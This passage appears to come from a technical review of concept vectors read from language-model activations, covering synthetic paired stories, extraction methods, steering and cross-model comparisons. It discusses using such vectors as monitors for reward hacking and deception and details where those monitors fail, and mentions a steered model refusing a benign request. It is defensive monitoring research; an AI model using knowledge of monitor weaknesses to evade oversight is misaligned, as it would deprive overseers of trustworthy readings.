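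Two generators, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, independently write ten setups for each of ten genres (including diaries, news reports, fables and memos) in each of five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German). This gives 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, and 2,072,000 for all 1,036 pairs. The collection cost about $500 to write, or 48 cents per pair.

The researchers ran the stories through base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. One pass over the collection took between five and seven hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor. They averaged the activations within each story as in the emotion study and took the difference in means:

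v = μ(genuine goal pursuit) − μ(reward hacking)

A positive cosine with v points towards genuine effort and a negative one towards reward hacking, so a monitor would flag cosines below some negative threshold. As with emotions, the cosine wouldn't show whether the model was gaming a task itself or only reading about an agent that was.

### How many stories are enough?

To find out how much data a vector needs, the researchers built vectors from small samples of stories. They tested each one on new stories and compared it with a vector from a separate sample. Each figure in the table is the median over the 1,036 pairs, and the ranges span the three instruction-tuned models.

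| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories per side, the vectors already classify well, yet two vectors for the same concept are about 65 degrees apart. A rough calculation explains how both can be true. Suppose each vector is the true direction v plus random noise from the choice of stories. Averaging over N stories shrinks the squared length of the noise in proportion to 1/N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in one vector is nearly perpendicular to v and to the noise in the other, so the cosine between the two vectors is about

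‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + s²/N) = N / (N + k)

where s² is the squared length of the noise when N is 1, and k = s²/‖v‖². A cosine of 0.43 at N = 8 gives k ≈ 10.6. The formula then predicts 128/138.6 ≈ 0.92 at N = 128, which is what the researchers found. The disagreement therefore looks like ordinary sampling error. If different samples had picked out different concepts, more stories would not have brought the vectors together in this way.

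By the same reasoning, the cosine between an eight-story vector and the true direction is about √0.43 ≈ 0.66. Such a vector can still separate stories that differ strongly in the concept, because the noise adds only a random amount to each reading. But someone who tested it on similar stories would see a respectable AUROC and might not realise that more than half of its squared length was noise. Another team's vector could perform equally well on the stories and disagree with it on other texts.

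The calculation also gives some evidence that writing stories in pairs helps. The researchers drew the samples in the table without keeping pairs together. When they split the full collection into halves of 500 stories per side and kept each story with its partner, the vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.994–0.995. The formula predicts only 0.979 for unpaired samples of that size. Matching the higher figure requires k ≈ 2.8, so paired stories seem to give the same precision with about a quarter of the data.

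### New languages, genres and writers

The researchers next computed the vector without one group of stories and tested it on that group. They also computed a vector from the omitted group alone and compared the directions of the two vectors. The figures are again medians, with ranges across the three models.

| Omitted group | AUROC on that group | Cosine with the group's own vector |
|---|---|---|
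| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

A vector built without any Russian stories or fables could thus classify them almost perfectly. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the stories follow the same guidance and were written to dramatise the concept, and simple word counts can also separate the two sides for most pairs.

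The cosines are more informative. They show that the direction changes more with the generator than with the language, so the vector partly reflects the habits of the model that wrote the stories. Both generators also worked from the same instructions, so text from human writers, or from people who are not trying to illustrate anything, could shift the direction further.

The format in which the model receives a story also affects the vectors. The researchers compared five formats, including the bare story, the story as a user's message and the story as the assistant's reply. Averaged over all pairs, the cosine between vectors from two formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98. The researchers call the vectors almost identical, which is fair for most uses. The lowest agreement was between the bare story and an assistant's reply to a detailed request. The base model read the bare story and the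 instruction-tuned model read the reply, so the change of model may explain part of the gap.

Most of the difference between formats consists of a few shifts that affect all the concepts together. Scherbakov and colleagues think these reflect register, the style of language that suits an essay or a chat. An operator who monitors an assistant's replies would therefore do better to compute the vectors from stories presented as assistant replies.

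### Finding the concepts in real text

The hardest test of the readings used text that wasn't written to illustrate a concept. The researchers took 128,000 opening exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 128,000 passages from web pages. For each side of each pair, they ranked the texts by their strongest token readings and kept the top 128. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then checked short spans around the five tokens with the strongest readings in each text and accepted the text if at least one span clearly expressed the concept.

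In each model, every pair had at least one accepted text. Between 1,025 and 1,030 of the 1,036 pairs had at least 16 accepted texts in whichever collection yielded more, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. Since the vectors came entirely from synthetic stories, these results are good evidence that they respond to something in ordinary language that fits their names.

This is much weaker evidence that concept vectors would work as monitors. The judge accepted only 49–54% of the texts it saw, even though these were the top 0.1% of each ranking. If an operator set the threshold at that level, about half the alarms would be false. This may be because the behaviour is rare rather than because of a flaw in the vector. If a collection of 128,000 texts contains only ten examples of a behaviour, even a perfect ranking would put 118 irrelevant texts in the top 128.

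The test can't measure how many cases a vector misses, because nobody checked the texts further down the ranking. Suppose the judge accepts 64 texts for some concept. If the collection contains 80 examples, the vector has found 80% of them, but if it contains 8,000, the vector has found less than 1%. The test also doesn't measure the false positive rate of a useful monitor. It always flags 128 texts, and a threshold low enough to catch most cases might raise many more false alarms.

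Another concern is that the judge was told the concept and which side of the pair each span was supposed to express. For a common quality such as formality, many randomly chosen web pages would presumably pass too. Without the acceptance rate for random texts, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the vector.

### Steering with the new vectors

The researchers also tested whether steering with the vectors affects what the models write. A language model drafted 24 prompts per pair that touched on the theme without favouring either side, such as a request for a social media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. The researchers left out one pair, about child sexual abuse material, because the drafting model produced no usable prompts for it. They steered at strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, on the same scale as in the emotion study.

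A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the prompt (r) and how fluent it was (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a reply that just repeats the concept's name earns nothing. A reply that expresses the concept fully and stays relevant but contains noticeable errors is rated 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average over all pairs was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B.

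These scores are moderate. An unsteered reply can also score above zero if it happens to lean in the intended direction, though steered replies scored higher on the same prompts. The loss of fluency varied widely. At its best layer and a strength of 0.5, Qwen3-8B gave highly repetitive replies 47% of the time when steered towards the opposite of the concept, compared with 2% for Gemma-2-9B.

Steering can also produce the expected change together with an unwanted one. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards terseness and a user asked for help with a note about a new office policy, the whole reply was "I can't help with that." The unsteered model had offered to help and asked to see the note. The vector may have represented some unhelpfulness as well as brevity.

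### Which concepts did worst?

No single group of concepts did worst on everything. The table shows examples from both ends of three tests.

| Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between vectors from separate samples | Uniformity vs diversity, leadership styles | Truthfulness vs lying, loyalty vs betrayal, egoism vs altruism |
| Stability across prompt formats | Comforting vs tormenting, violence vs safety | Working backwards from a goal, verbosity vs terseness, calibrated certainty vs false precision |
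| Examples in real text | Formality vs casualness | Safe memory access vs memory errors, attacks on a model's safety rules |

The first row matters most for safety. Truthfulness vs lying and goal alignment vs goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a stand-in for its real objective, were both among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle on a stable direction in all three models. Pairs with similar wording on both sides tended to converge more slowly, and an honest story and a dishonest one can use almost the same words. A deception monitor will therefore probably need more stories than the typical concept requires. A small pilot can help, because AUROC with only eight stories per side predicted well which directions would be reproducible (rank correlations of 0.77–0.82).

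The concepts whose vectors change most between formats describe how someone produces or presents an answer. Working backwards from a goal, for example, is a procedure that may look quite different in a diary, a memo and a chat reply. Vectors for emotional and moral conduct hardly change. The difference is modest, since vectors for even the most format-sensitive pairs agreed at around 0.9 across formats.

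The lack of real examples for code and adversarial behaviour is harder to interpret. Few people discuss memory errors in casual chats, so the collections may have contained few examples. The stories used to compute the vectors could also be the problem. A 300-word story about a memory error differs from code that contains one, so the resulting vector may respond to people talking about bugs rather than to the bugs themselves.

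That problem limits how far the results extend to arbitrary concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues believe the recipe could scale to millions of concepts in any domain. But they chose these 1,036 for their relevance to AI safety, and most are things that a character in a story can do, feel or believe. Success with them is weak evidence that the recipe would work for a property that is hard to dramatise, such as whether a number is prime.

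## Which way of computing the vector works best?

No method of detecting a concept is best in every case, and the simplest methods usually come within a few percentage points of the most elaborate. The choice of token, layer or prompt wording often changes the result more than the choice of method. The emotion study, the persona vectors and the paired stories all used the difference in means. Other methods start from similar examples but compute the direction differently.

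### Simple methods

The difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups of activations. It has no settings to tune, but it ignores how widely the activations spread around those centres.

Principal component analysis uses the differences between individual texts. In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied it to language models under the name linear artificial tomography (LAT). Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, describe the steps. The researcher splits the activations into random pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and scales each difference to length 1. The concept vector is the direction u along which these differences vary most. If the differences are d₁, d₂ and so on, and average to roughly zero, u is the vector of length 1 that maximises

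(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · dₙ)²

A variant pairs each text that has the concept with one that lacks it, subtracts their activations, and skips the scaling. The result can depend on which texts are paired. In the urgency example, the urgent texts had activations (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3), and the calm ones had (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Subtracting the calm texts in that order gives (3, −1, 3) and (1, 3, 1), and the best direction is a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Swapping the two calm texts gives (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and the best direction is then a multiple of (2, 1, 2), the difference in means. The pairing matters less with hundreds of pairs. The more serious weakness is that the largest variation may be unrelated to the concept. If the texts differ more in length than in urgency, the vector may represent length.

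Logistic regression trains a classifier. It gives each activation h a probability of containing the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and w becomes the concept vector. Linear regression is similar but fits w · h + b directly to labels of 0 and 1. Unlike the difference in means, both methods give less weight to directions in which the texts vary regardless of the concept. With thousands of dimensions, however, a classifier can easily separate a few hundred examples by chance, so researchers usually penalize large weights.

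The cheapest method needs a single prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether Claude models notice changes to their own activations. The prompt for a word is "Tell me about {word}", and the vector is the activation on that prompt minus the activation on a control:

v = h("Tell me about bread") − h(control)

If the control is the same question about other words, subtracting it removes the effect of the phrase "tell me about". When Lindsey added such vectors to the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models detected the change and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The vectors also worked for reading concepts from activations. In one test, the model was told to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and the reading for "aquariums" rose during the sentence. When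 the model was told not to think about aquariums, the reading rose less but was still above the baseline.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* extended the method to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and found that many of the vectors share a component. The largest axis of variation among the vectors accounts for 18.4% of the variance, with one end promoting words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and the other promoting "confused" and "ambiguous". A reading from the "orchids" vector may therefore depend partly on how factual the text is.

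Using a single prompt also makes it impossible to average out that prompt's peculiarities. The method suits things that a word can name, like bread or orchids, better than behaviours, because "Tell me about deception" makes the model prepare to explain deception. The resulting vector may respond to a lecture on deception and miss an actual lie.

### Recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a recursive feature machine (RFM), a method that can learn curved relationships and still return directions. It works as follows:

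1. **Kernel regression.** At one layer, fit a function f that predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to the n training activations:

   f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + α₂K(h, h₂) + … + αₙK(h, hₙ)

   The similarity K falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart:

   K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / r)

Here r sets how fast the similarity falls, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. At the start, all directions count equally.

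2. **Average gradient outer product.** At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f, which lists how much f changes when each number in the activation increases slightly. Multiply every entry of the gradient by every other entry to get a square table, and average the tables:

   M = (∇f(h₁)∇f(h₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(hₙ)∇f(hₙ)ᵀ) / n

3. **Repeat.** Go back to the regression with the new M. Distances now count for more along the directions that influenced the prediction.

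4. **Top eigenvector.** After a few rounds, take the direction in which M is largest. This is the layer's concept vector. The researcher can also keep the next few directions.

5. **Combine layers.** Do the same at every layer, take a reading on each vector, and train a second predictor on all these readings together.

A small example with two numbers per activation shows why the method averages tables instead of gradients. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) at one text and (−3, 1) at another. The first number strongly affects the prediction at both texts, but in opposite directions, so its effects cancel and the average gradient is (0, 1). The table for (3, 1) has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), and the table for (−3, 1) has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1). Their average has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), and its top eigenvector is (1, 0), which picks out the first number.

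Squaring also removes the sign, so (−1, 0) is an equally valid answer. Researchers use the labels to choose the sign. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does this for all its methods by flipping any vector whose readings correlate negatively with the presence of the concept.

The final detector contains at least one concept vector for each layer and a predictor that combines their readings, rather than a single vector with a threshold. It still takes little compute to run, but its performance does not show how well any single vector would do.

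### What the extra steps gain

In February 2026, *Science* published a larger study by the same team, covering 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples from each class: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (medievalist), moods (boastful), favourite places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used about 100 prompts related to it and 100 unrelated ones.

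According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 processor. The method also worked in other languages, including Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

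The test of the 512 concepts measured steering, so the evidence on detection comes from benchmarks of false, harmful or toxic text. The table gives the accuracy that Beaglehole and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint on three hallucination tests, using Llama-3.1-8B activations. For the middle column, they learned the directions from question answering and applied them to hallucinations in general.

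| Method | HaluEval, question answering | HaluEval, general | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
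| LAT | 77.3% | 80.1% | 54.5% |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 76.8% | 54.3% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% |

On question answering, RFMs at all layers beat logistic regression at one layer by one percentage point, LAT by 16.5 points and GPT-4o by nearly 29. However, GPT-4o had only a prompt, while the detectors had labelled examples from the benchmark, and it is a 2024 model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how activation-based detectors would perform against a current judge model. The GPT-4o figures may also contain a copying error, because they are identical for the two HaluEval tests, including the error margins and another score.

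The gain is larger when the task changes. On general hallucinations, the combined RFMs beat single-layer logistic regression by almost 13 points. But linear regression at all layers did as well as the RFMs, so most of that gain seems to come from combining layers and the choice of regression. On FAVA, the RFMs' lead of about two points over linear regression is within the error margin of about four. Combining layers doesn't always help. On HaluEval-Wild, which has only 50 test queries, the best single-layer RFM reached 70.2%, and no combination exceeded 66.7%.

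The results for harmful and toxic text are just as mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most cases and raises few false alarms. For harmful requests to AI agents, detectors using one layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.814 with an RFM, 0.783 with linear regression and 0.564 with logistic regression. For toxic chats, a single-layer RFM scored 0.566, below linear regression at 0.648. Combining layers raised the RFM's score to 0.722. For distinguishing truthful from untruthful answers in Llama-3.3-70B, the three methods scored between 0.907 and 0.909.

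These detection tests did not include the difference in means, but the preprint's steering tests did. In those tests, how much the method mattered also depended on the task. All the methods could steer a model into translating between human languages, with similar ratings. For translating Python programs into JavaScript, RFMs did best and principal components produced no valid programs. In another test, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to take "Newton" to mean the American football player Cam Newton. With an RFM vector, the model described his football career. With principal components it called him a basketball champion, and with linear regression it said he invented baseball.

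### The choice of token

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested five methods on the same 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Radhakrishnan also co-led the *Science* study. Each concept prompt began with an instruction, such as one to play someone afraid of marriage, which the contrasting prompts lacked. The researchers varied the token at which they recorded the activation, always using one from the short header between the prompt's own words and the assistant's reply.

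The researchers used a judge model to check whether the steered answers to five questions expressed the concept, and counted the best result over several steering strengths. The table gives the average success rate.

| Method | Marker that opens the header | Marker that closes the header | Token chosen separately at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 49.4% | 42.1% | 74.4% |
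| Principal components | 49.1% | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 40.2% | 50.8% |

In the last column, the researchers chose the token that drew most heavily on the instruction through attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier tokens. With that choice, the difference in means came within four points of the RFM. It also did far better than an RFM at the closing marker, which the *Science* study had used. The effect of token choice is clearest for fears, where the success rate with RFMs was 74.5% at the opening marker and 10.3% at the closing one. For moods, the rate rose from 72.5% to 99.0%.

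Computing the vector at a fixed token can therefore miss a usable direction for a concept that is easy to find a few tokens earlier. Failing to find a vector at one position is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

The labels matter too. An instruction to act afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky, but both prompts get a label of 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced this label with the token's attention to the instruction, which raised the RFM's success rate from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the attention-based labels lowered the rate from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they did slightly better only when the researchers tripled the number of prompts. These are all steering results, so the best token for a monitor still needs to be tested.

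### Naming concepts or discovering them

Every method so far requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order: it learns its components without labels, and a language model then names each one by looking at texts that activate it. The reading for one component is

a = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b come from training and σ sets weak values to zero.

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark to compare the two approaches in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts from the published names of sparse autoencoder components, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and another 72 responses served as the contrast set. The examples for each concept cost less than one cent in total. The test set also contained deliberately difficult examples that used a related word in a different sense,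 such as "river bank" for a concept about money.

The detection column gives the average AUROC. The steering column gives the same kind of 0-to-2 score that Scherbakov and colleagues used for their paired stories.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
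| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder component chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder component chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal components | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means scored highest at detection, though it was statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. Autoencoder components chosen by name did much worse. When the researchers instead chose the component that best separated the two groups of labelled examples, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder had therefore usually learned something close to the concept, and much of the problem was the names. Wu and colleagues note that automatically generated names often describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

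Word counts scored highly, probably because many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary. The gap between word counts and the difference in means widened when the researchers added 3,600 texts without the concept, leaving it in only about 1% of texts. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference in means and from 0.881 to 0.529 for word counts. Using activations would therefore help a monitor for a rare behaviour more than one would expect from the AUROC scores. The F1 scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that maximised them.

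These results favour starting from a named concept when an operator knows what to look for. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that searching through unlabelled components is like "going fishing with a big net" for one species, whereas his team uses bait for the right fish. Adding a vector requires only new examples and leaves the existing vectors unchanged.

However, people can't write examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of, so a list of named concepts won't cover it. An autoencoder might reveal an unexpected component that becomes active before a model misbehaves. But someone has to sort through thousands of components, many with misleading names, and a concept may have no component of its own. Wu and colleagues point out that the approaches can also be combined. An operator could use an autoencoder to find a suspicious pattern, then collect labelled examples of it and compute a concept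 vector for the monitor.

### Directions for steering and directions for detection

The linear probe in the benchmark detected concepts almost perfectly but hardly steered the model. An example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three texts, A, B and C, each with two versions, one without the concept and one with it.

| Text | Without the concept | With the concept |
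|---|---|---|
| A | (−10, 0) | (−6, 1) |
| B | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| C | (10, 0) | (14, 1) |

The difference in means is (4, 1). Adding it to any activation on the left gives the activation on the right, so it is ideal for steering. It is a poor detector because the first number varies so much between texts. The readings are −40, 0 and 40 without the concept and −23, 17 and 57 with it, which gives an AUROC of only 6/9, or 0.67. The direction (0, 1) separates the groups perfectly, with readings of 0 and 1. But adding it to text A gives (−10, 1), which a detector would classify as having the concept even though it matches no real text with the concept.

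Beaglehole and colleagues make the same geometric point and find it surprising that one direction so often works for both reading and writing a concept. For instance, telling English from Chinese is easy, but there is no obvious reason why the direction that separates them should also make a model translate. Sparse autoencoders don't rely on one direction for both, because each component has separate directions for reading and writing.

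*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) suggests that a method with a good record in steering can be a weaker choice for detection. The researchers expected RFM vectors to do best because of their success with the 512 concepts. They tested how well vectors could detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters, using 2,000 expert-labelled sentences per topic. This test is harder and more realistic than one that uses text a language model wrote to illustrate a concept.

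A linear probe was more accurate than the top RFM vector for all three topics in all four models, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Five of the twelve differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on 100 labelled sentences matched an RFM vector built from 1,000 in seven of the twelve cases. Averaging the top five RFM vectors usually made the results worse, perhaps because the extra vectors represent side issues.

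The comparison was not quite even, though, because the probe learned how much weight to give each layer, while Hazenoot and colleagues averaged the RFM readings over the layers. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained a second predictor to combine the layers, and it accounted for much of their success. Hazenoot and colleagues also didn't test steering, so their results don't show whether the same vectors would steer well.

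Prompt wording changed accuracy by more than the average gap between the methods. The researchers placed each sentence inside a short instruction that told the model which topic to consider. On the governance sentences, seven versions of this instruction changed the RFM vectors' accuracy by 7 to 9 points and the probe's by 3 to 5. Versions that defined the topic did better than the bare sentence or a short question. A monitor that reads a model's activations during normal use cannot add such an instruction without changing what the model does, so its readings may be less accurate than those in these tests.

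The same is true of the choice of layer, since layers that don't steer Claude well can also give useful readings. An operator who only wants to detect a concept should therefore choose the layer and the method by their accuracy on labelled texts like the ones the monitor will be used on.

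## What stays the same when the model changes?

The relations between concept vectors change little across the models that researchers have compared so far. For example, the vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and pleasant emotions lie far from unpleasant ones. Other properties change, including the layer where a concept is easiest to find, the strength of the arousal axis and the words a vector promotes. An operator who reruns the recipe on a new model has to check these again.

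### Comparing models with different axes

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per activation and Gemma 2 27B has 4,608, so the cosine between a fear vector from one and a fear vector from the other is undefined. But within each model, the cosine between fear and joy is a single number, and rotating the whole activation space doesn't change it. Researchers can therefore compare the models using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They compute the cosine between every pair of concept vectors within each model, then correlate the two tables of cosines.

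Here are three concept vectors in two imaginary models, one with two numbers per activation and one with three:

| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (3, 4) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Anxious | (4, 3) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Joyful | (−4, 3) | (−2, 2, −1) |

They give these cosines:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and anxious | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Afraid and joyful | 0 | 0 |
| Anxious and joyful | −0.28 | −0.44 |

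The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. Swapping "anxious" and "joyful" in model B would change its column to 0, 0.89 and −0.44 and lower the correlation to 0.03. Three pairs are too few to prove anything, but 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs.

A table can match even when the readings are wrong. Suppose a bug turns all of model A's vectors by 90 degrees and leaves its activations alone. The vectors become (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). The cosines between them stay the same, but the "afraid" vector is now the old "joyful" vector, so the fear monitor responds to joy. Because the analysis compares vectors only with each other, labelled texts are needed to check whether they respond to the right thing.

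### Emotions in other models

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3 1B. Jeong gave each model the same short passages about 21 emotional states, one of them neutral, recorded the activation at the last token of each passage, and subtracted the average over all 21 states. Jeong then compared the models' resulting tables by rank correlation.

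The correlations among the five instruction-tuned models other than Gemma ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The two generations of Llama, which Jeong counts as separate families, had the highest correlation of the ten pairs. Within each of these five families, the base and instruction-tuned versions had a correlation of at least 0.92, so instruction tuning had little effect on the arrangement.

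Gemma-3 1B was an exception, since its base version correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other models, including its own tuned version. Jeong excluded it from the main claim because its activations on unrelated sentences were almost parallel (average cosine 0.997), which makes cosines unreliable. Numerical error may also have contributed, since the model's later layers produced invalid values in the 16-bit number format that Jeong used. Hollowell had the same problem with that format in Gemma 2 27B and switched to another. Three sizes of Gemma 2 and a small Gemma 4 model show the usual valence axis, so the failure probably doesn't extend to Gemma models in general.

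Hollowell's replication in the base version of Gemma 2 27B followed the original method most closely, with 1,200 new stories for each of the 171 emotions. The main axis accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) then ran the same stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B.

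*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used far fewer texts. It had two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both collections through both models. The table gives the correlations of the first two axes with human ratings of valence and arousal.

| Model | Stories per emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
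| Gemma 2 27B, base | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2, five other versions | 1,200 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.58 |
| Apertus-8B, best result | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best result | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures in the last two rows are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest across all layers and both story collections. They also use a different set of human ratings. The gap between Claude and Gemma 2 27B could be due to chance, since only 45 emotions had ratings. The 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. Still, valence appears clearly in every row, even with only nine stories per emotion.

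The six Gemma 2 models agreed almost perfectly. Hollowell compared their tables in nine pairings, using cosine instead of rank correlation, and got 0.992 to 0.996. To see how much of the remaining difference was chance, Hollowell repeatedly redrew the stories at random and recomputed the table for the same model. In 95% of cases, two such tables agreed at 0.9976 or higher. The models therefore differ by more than the choice of stories explains, but only slightly. These six models share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so one would expect them to agree more closely than Jeong's models did.

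The model sizes differ most in how much valence dominates. Its axis accounts for 31.6% of the variance in emotion vectors in the base 2B model and 26.7% in the base 27B model, so the larger model spreads them over more directions. Even so, a simple classifier identified the emotion of new stories about equally well at every size.

### A thousand concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues extended the comparison beyond emotions with their 1,036 pairs of opposites. For each concept, they computed its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, then correlated those cosines between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and 90% of the concepts scored at least 0.967.

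Procedures scored lowest, such as finding an exact closed-form solution (0.868) and working backwards from a goal (0.896). Setting boundaries and active listening scored above 0.994. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for broad questions about which concepts lie near each other, one of these models can be used in place of the other two.

That conclusion is reasonable for broad questions, but a monitor usually depends on finer ones. The researchers found that a few directions account for most of the variation among the 1,036 vectors. In Qwen3-8B, six directions account for 64% of it. The first separates good from bad, the second order from spontaneity, and the third authenticity from pretence. The other three concern ambition, admitting uncertainty and tradition. The same six appear in the other two models in the same order, and about two-thirds of the typical vector's squared length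 lies along them.

A profile correlation of 0.987 may therefore mostly show that the models represent these broad qualities similarly. If both models place deception and cruelty at the bad end of the first direction, those concepts will have similar profiles in both. A deception monitor has to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake or a cruel remark. That distinction may be in the remaining third of the vector, where the models could differ without lowering the correlation much.

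### Differences in procedure

Results can differ more between two studies of the same model than between two models in the same study. Jeong examined this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by changing the procedure and correlating the new table of results with the old one. In some versions of the procedure, the model wrote emotional texts while Jeong recorded its activations.

| Change in procedure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
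|---|---|---|
| The model writes texts instead of reading passages | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings change together while the model writes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The model runs with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts, the layer, the token and the contrast set. Jeong concludes that such details can matter more than the choice between reading and writing. Jeong also concludes that compressing a model to 8-bit numbers can change how its emotions are arranged.

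The correlations are probably too low, because the vectors came from very few texts. One version of the writing procedure used a single text per emotion. Another ran each of five prompts ten times, but the model always chose the most likely next token, so the ten runs of each prompt should have produced the same text. Even in the study of 1,036 concepts, vectors from a handful of stories agreed poorly, so the near-zero correlations here may be largely noise. The 8-bit model also wrote its own texts, so the last row reflects both compression and different texts. Jeong's paper describes one condition in two incompatible ways, which makes the second row harder to interpret.

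These objections don't change the practical advice. Anyone comparing vectors across models should use the same texts, token, contrast set and number format, and report them. Otherwise, a difference in procedure can be mistaken for a difference between models.

### Arousal

Arousal is the clearest example of a result that depends on details such as the choice of layer. The base version of Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33, so Hollowell had to round. The second axis correlated with arousal at 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. That difference is almost as large as the whole increase from the 2B model to the 27B model, so the apparent effect of model size may come from rounding.

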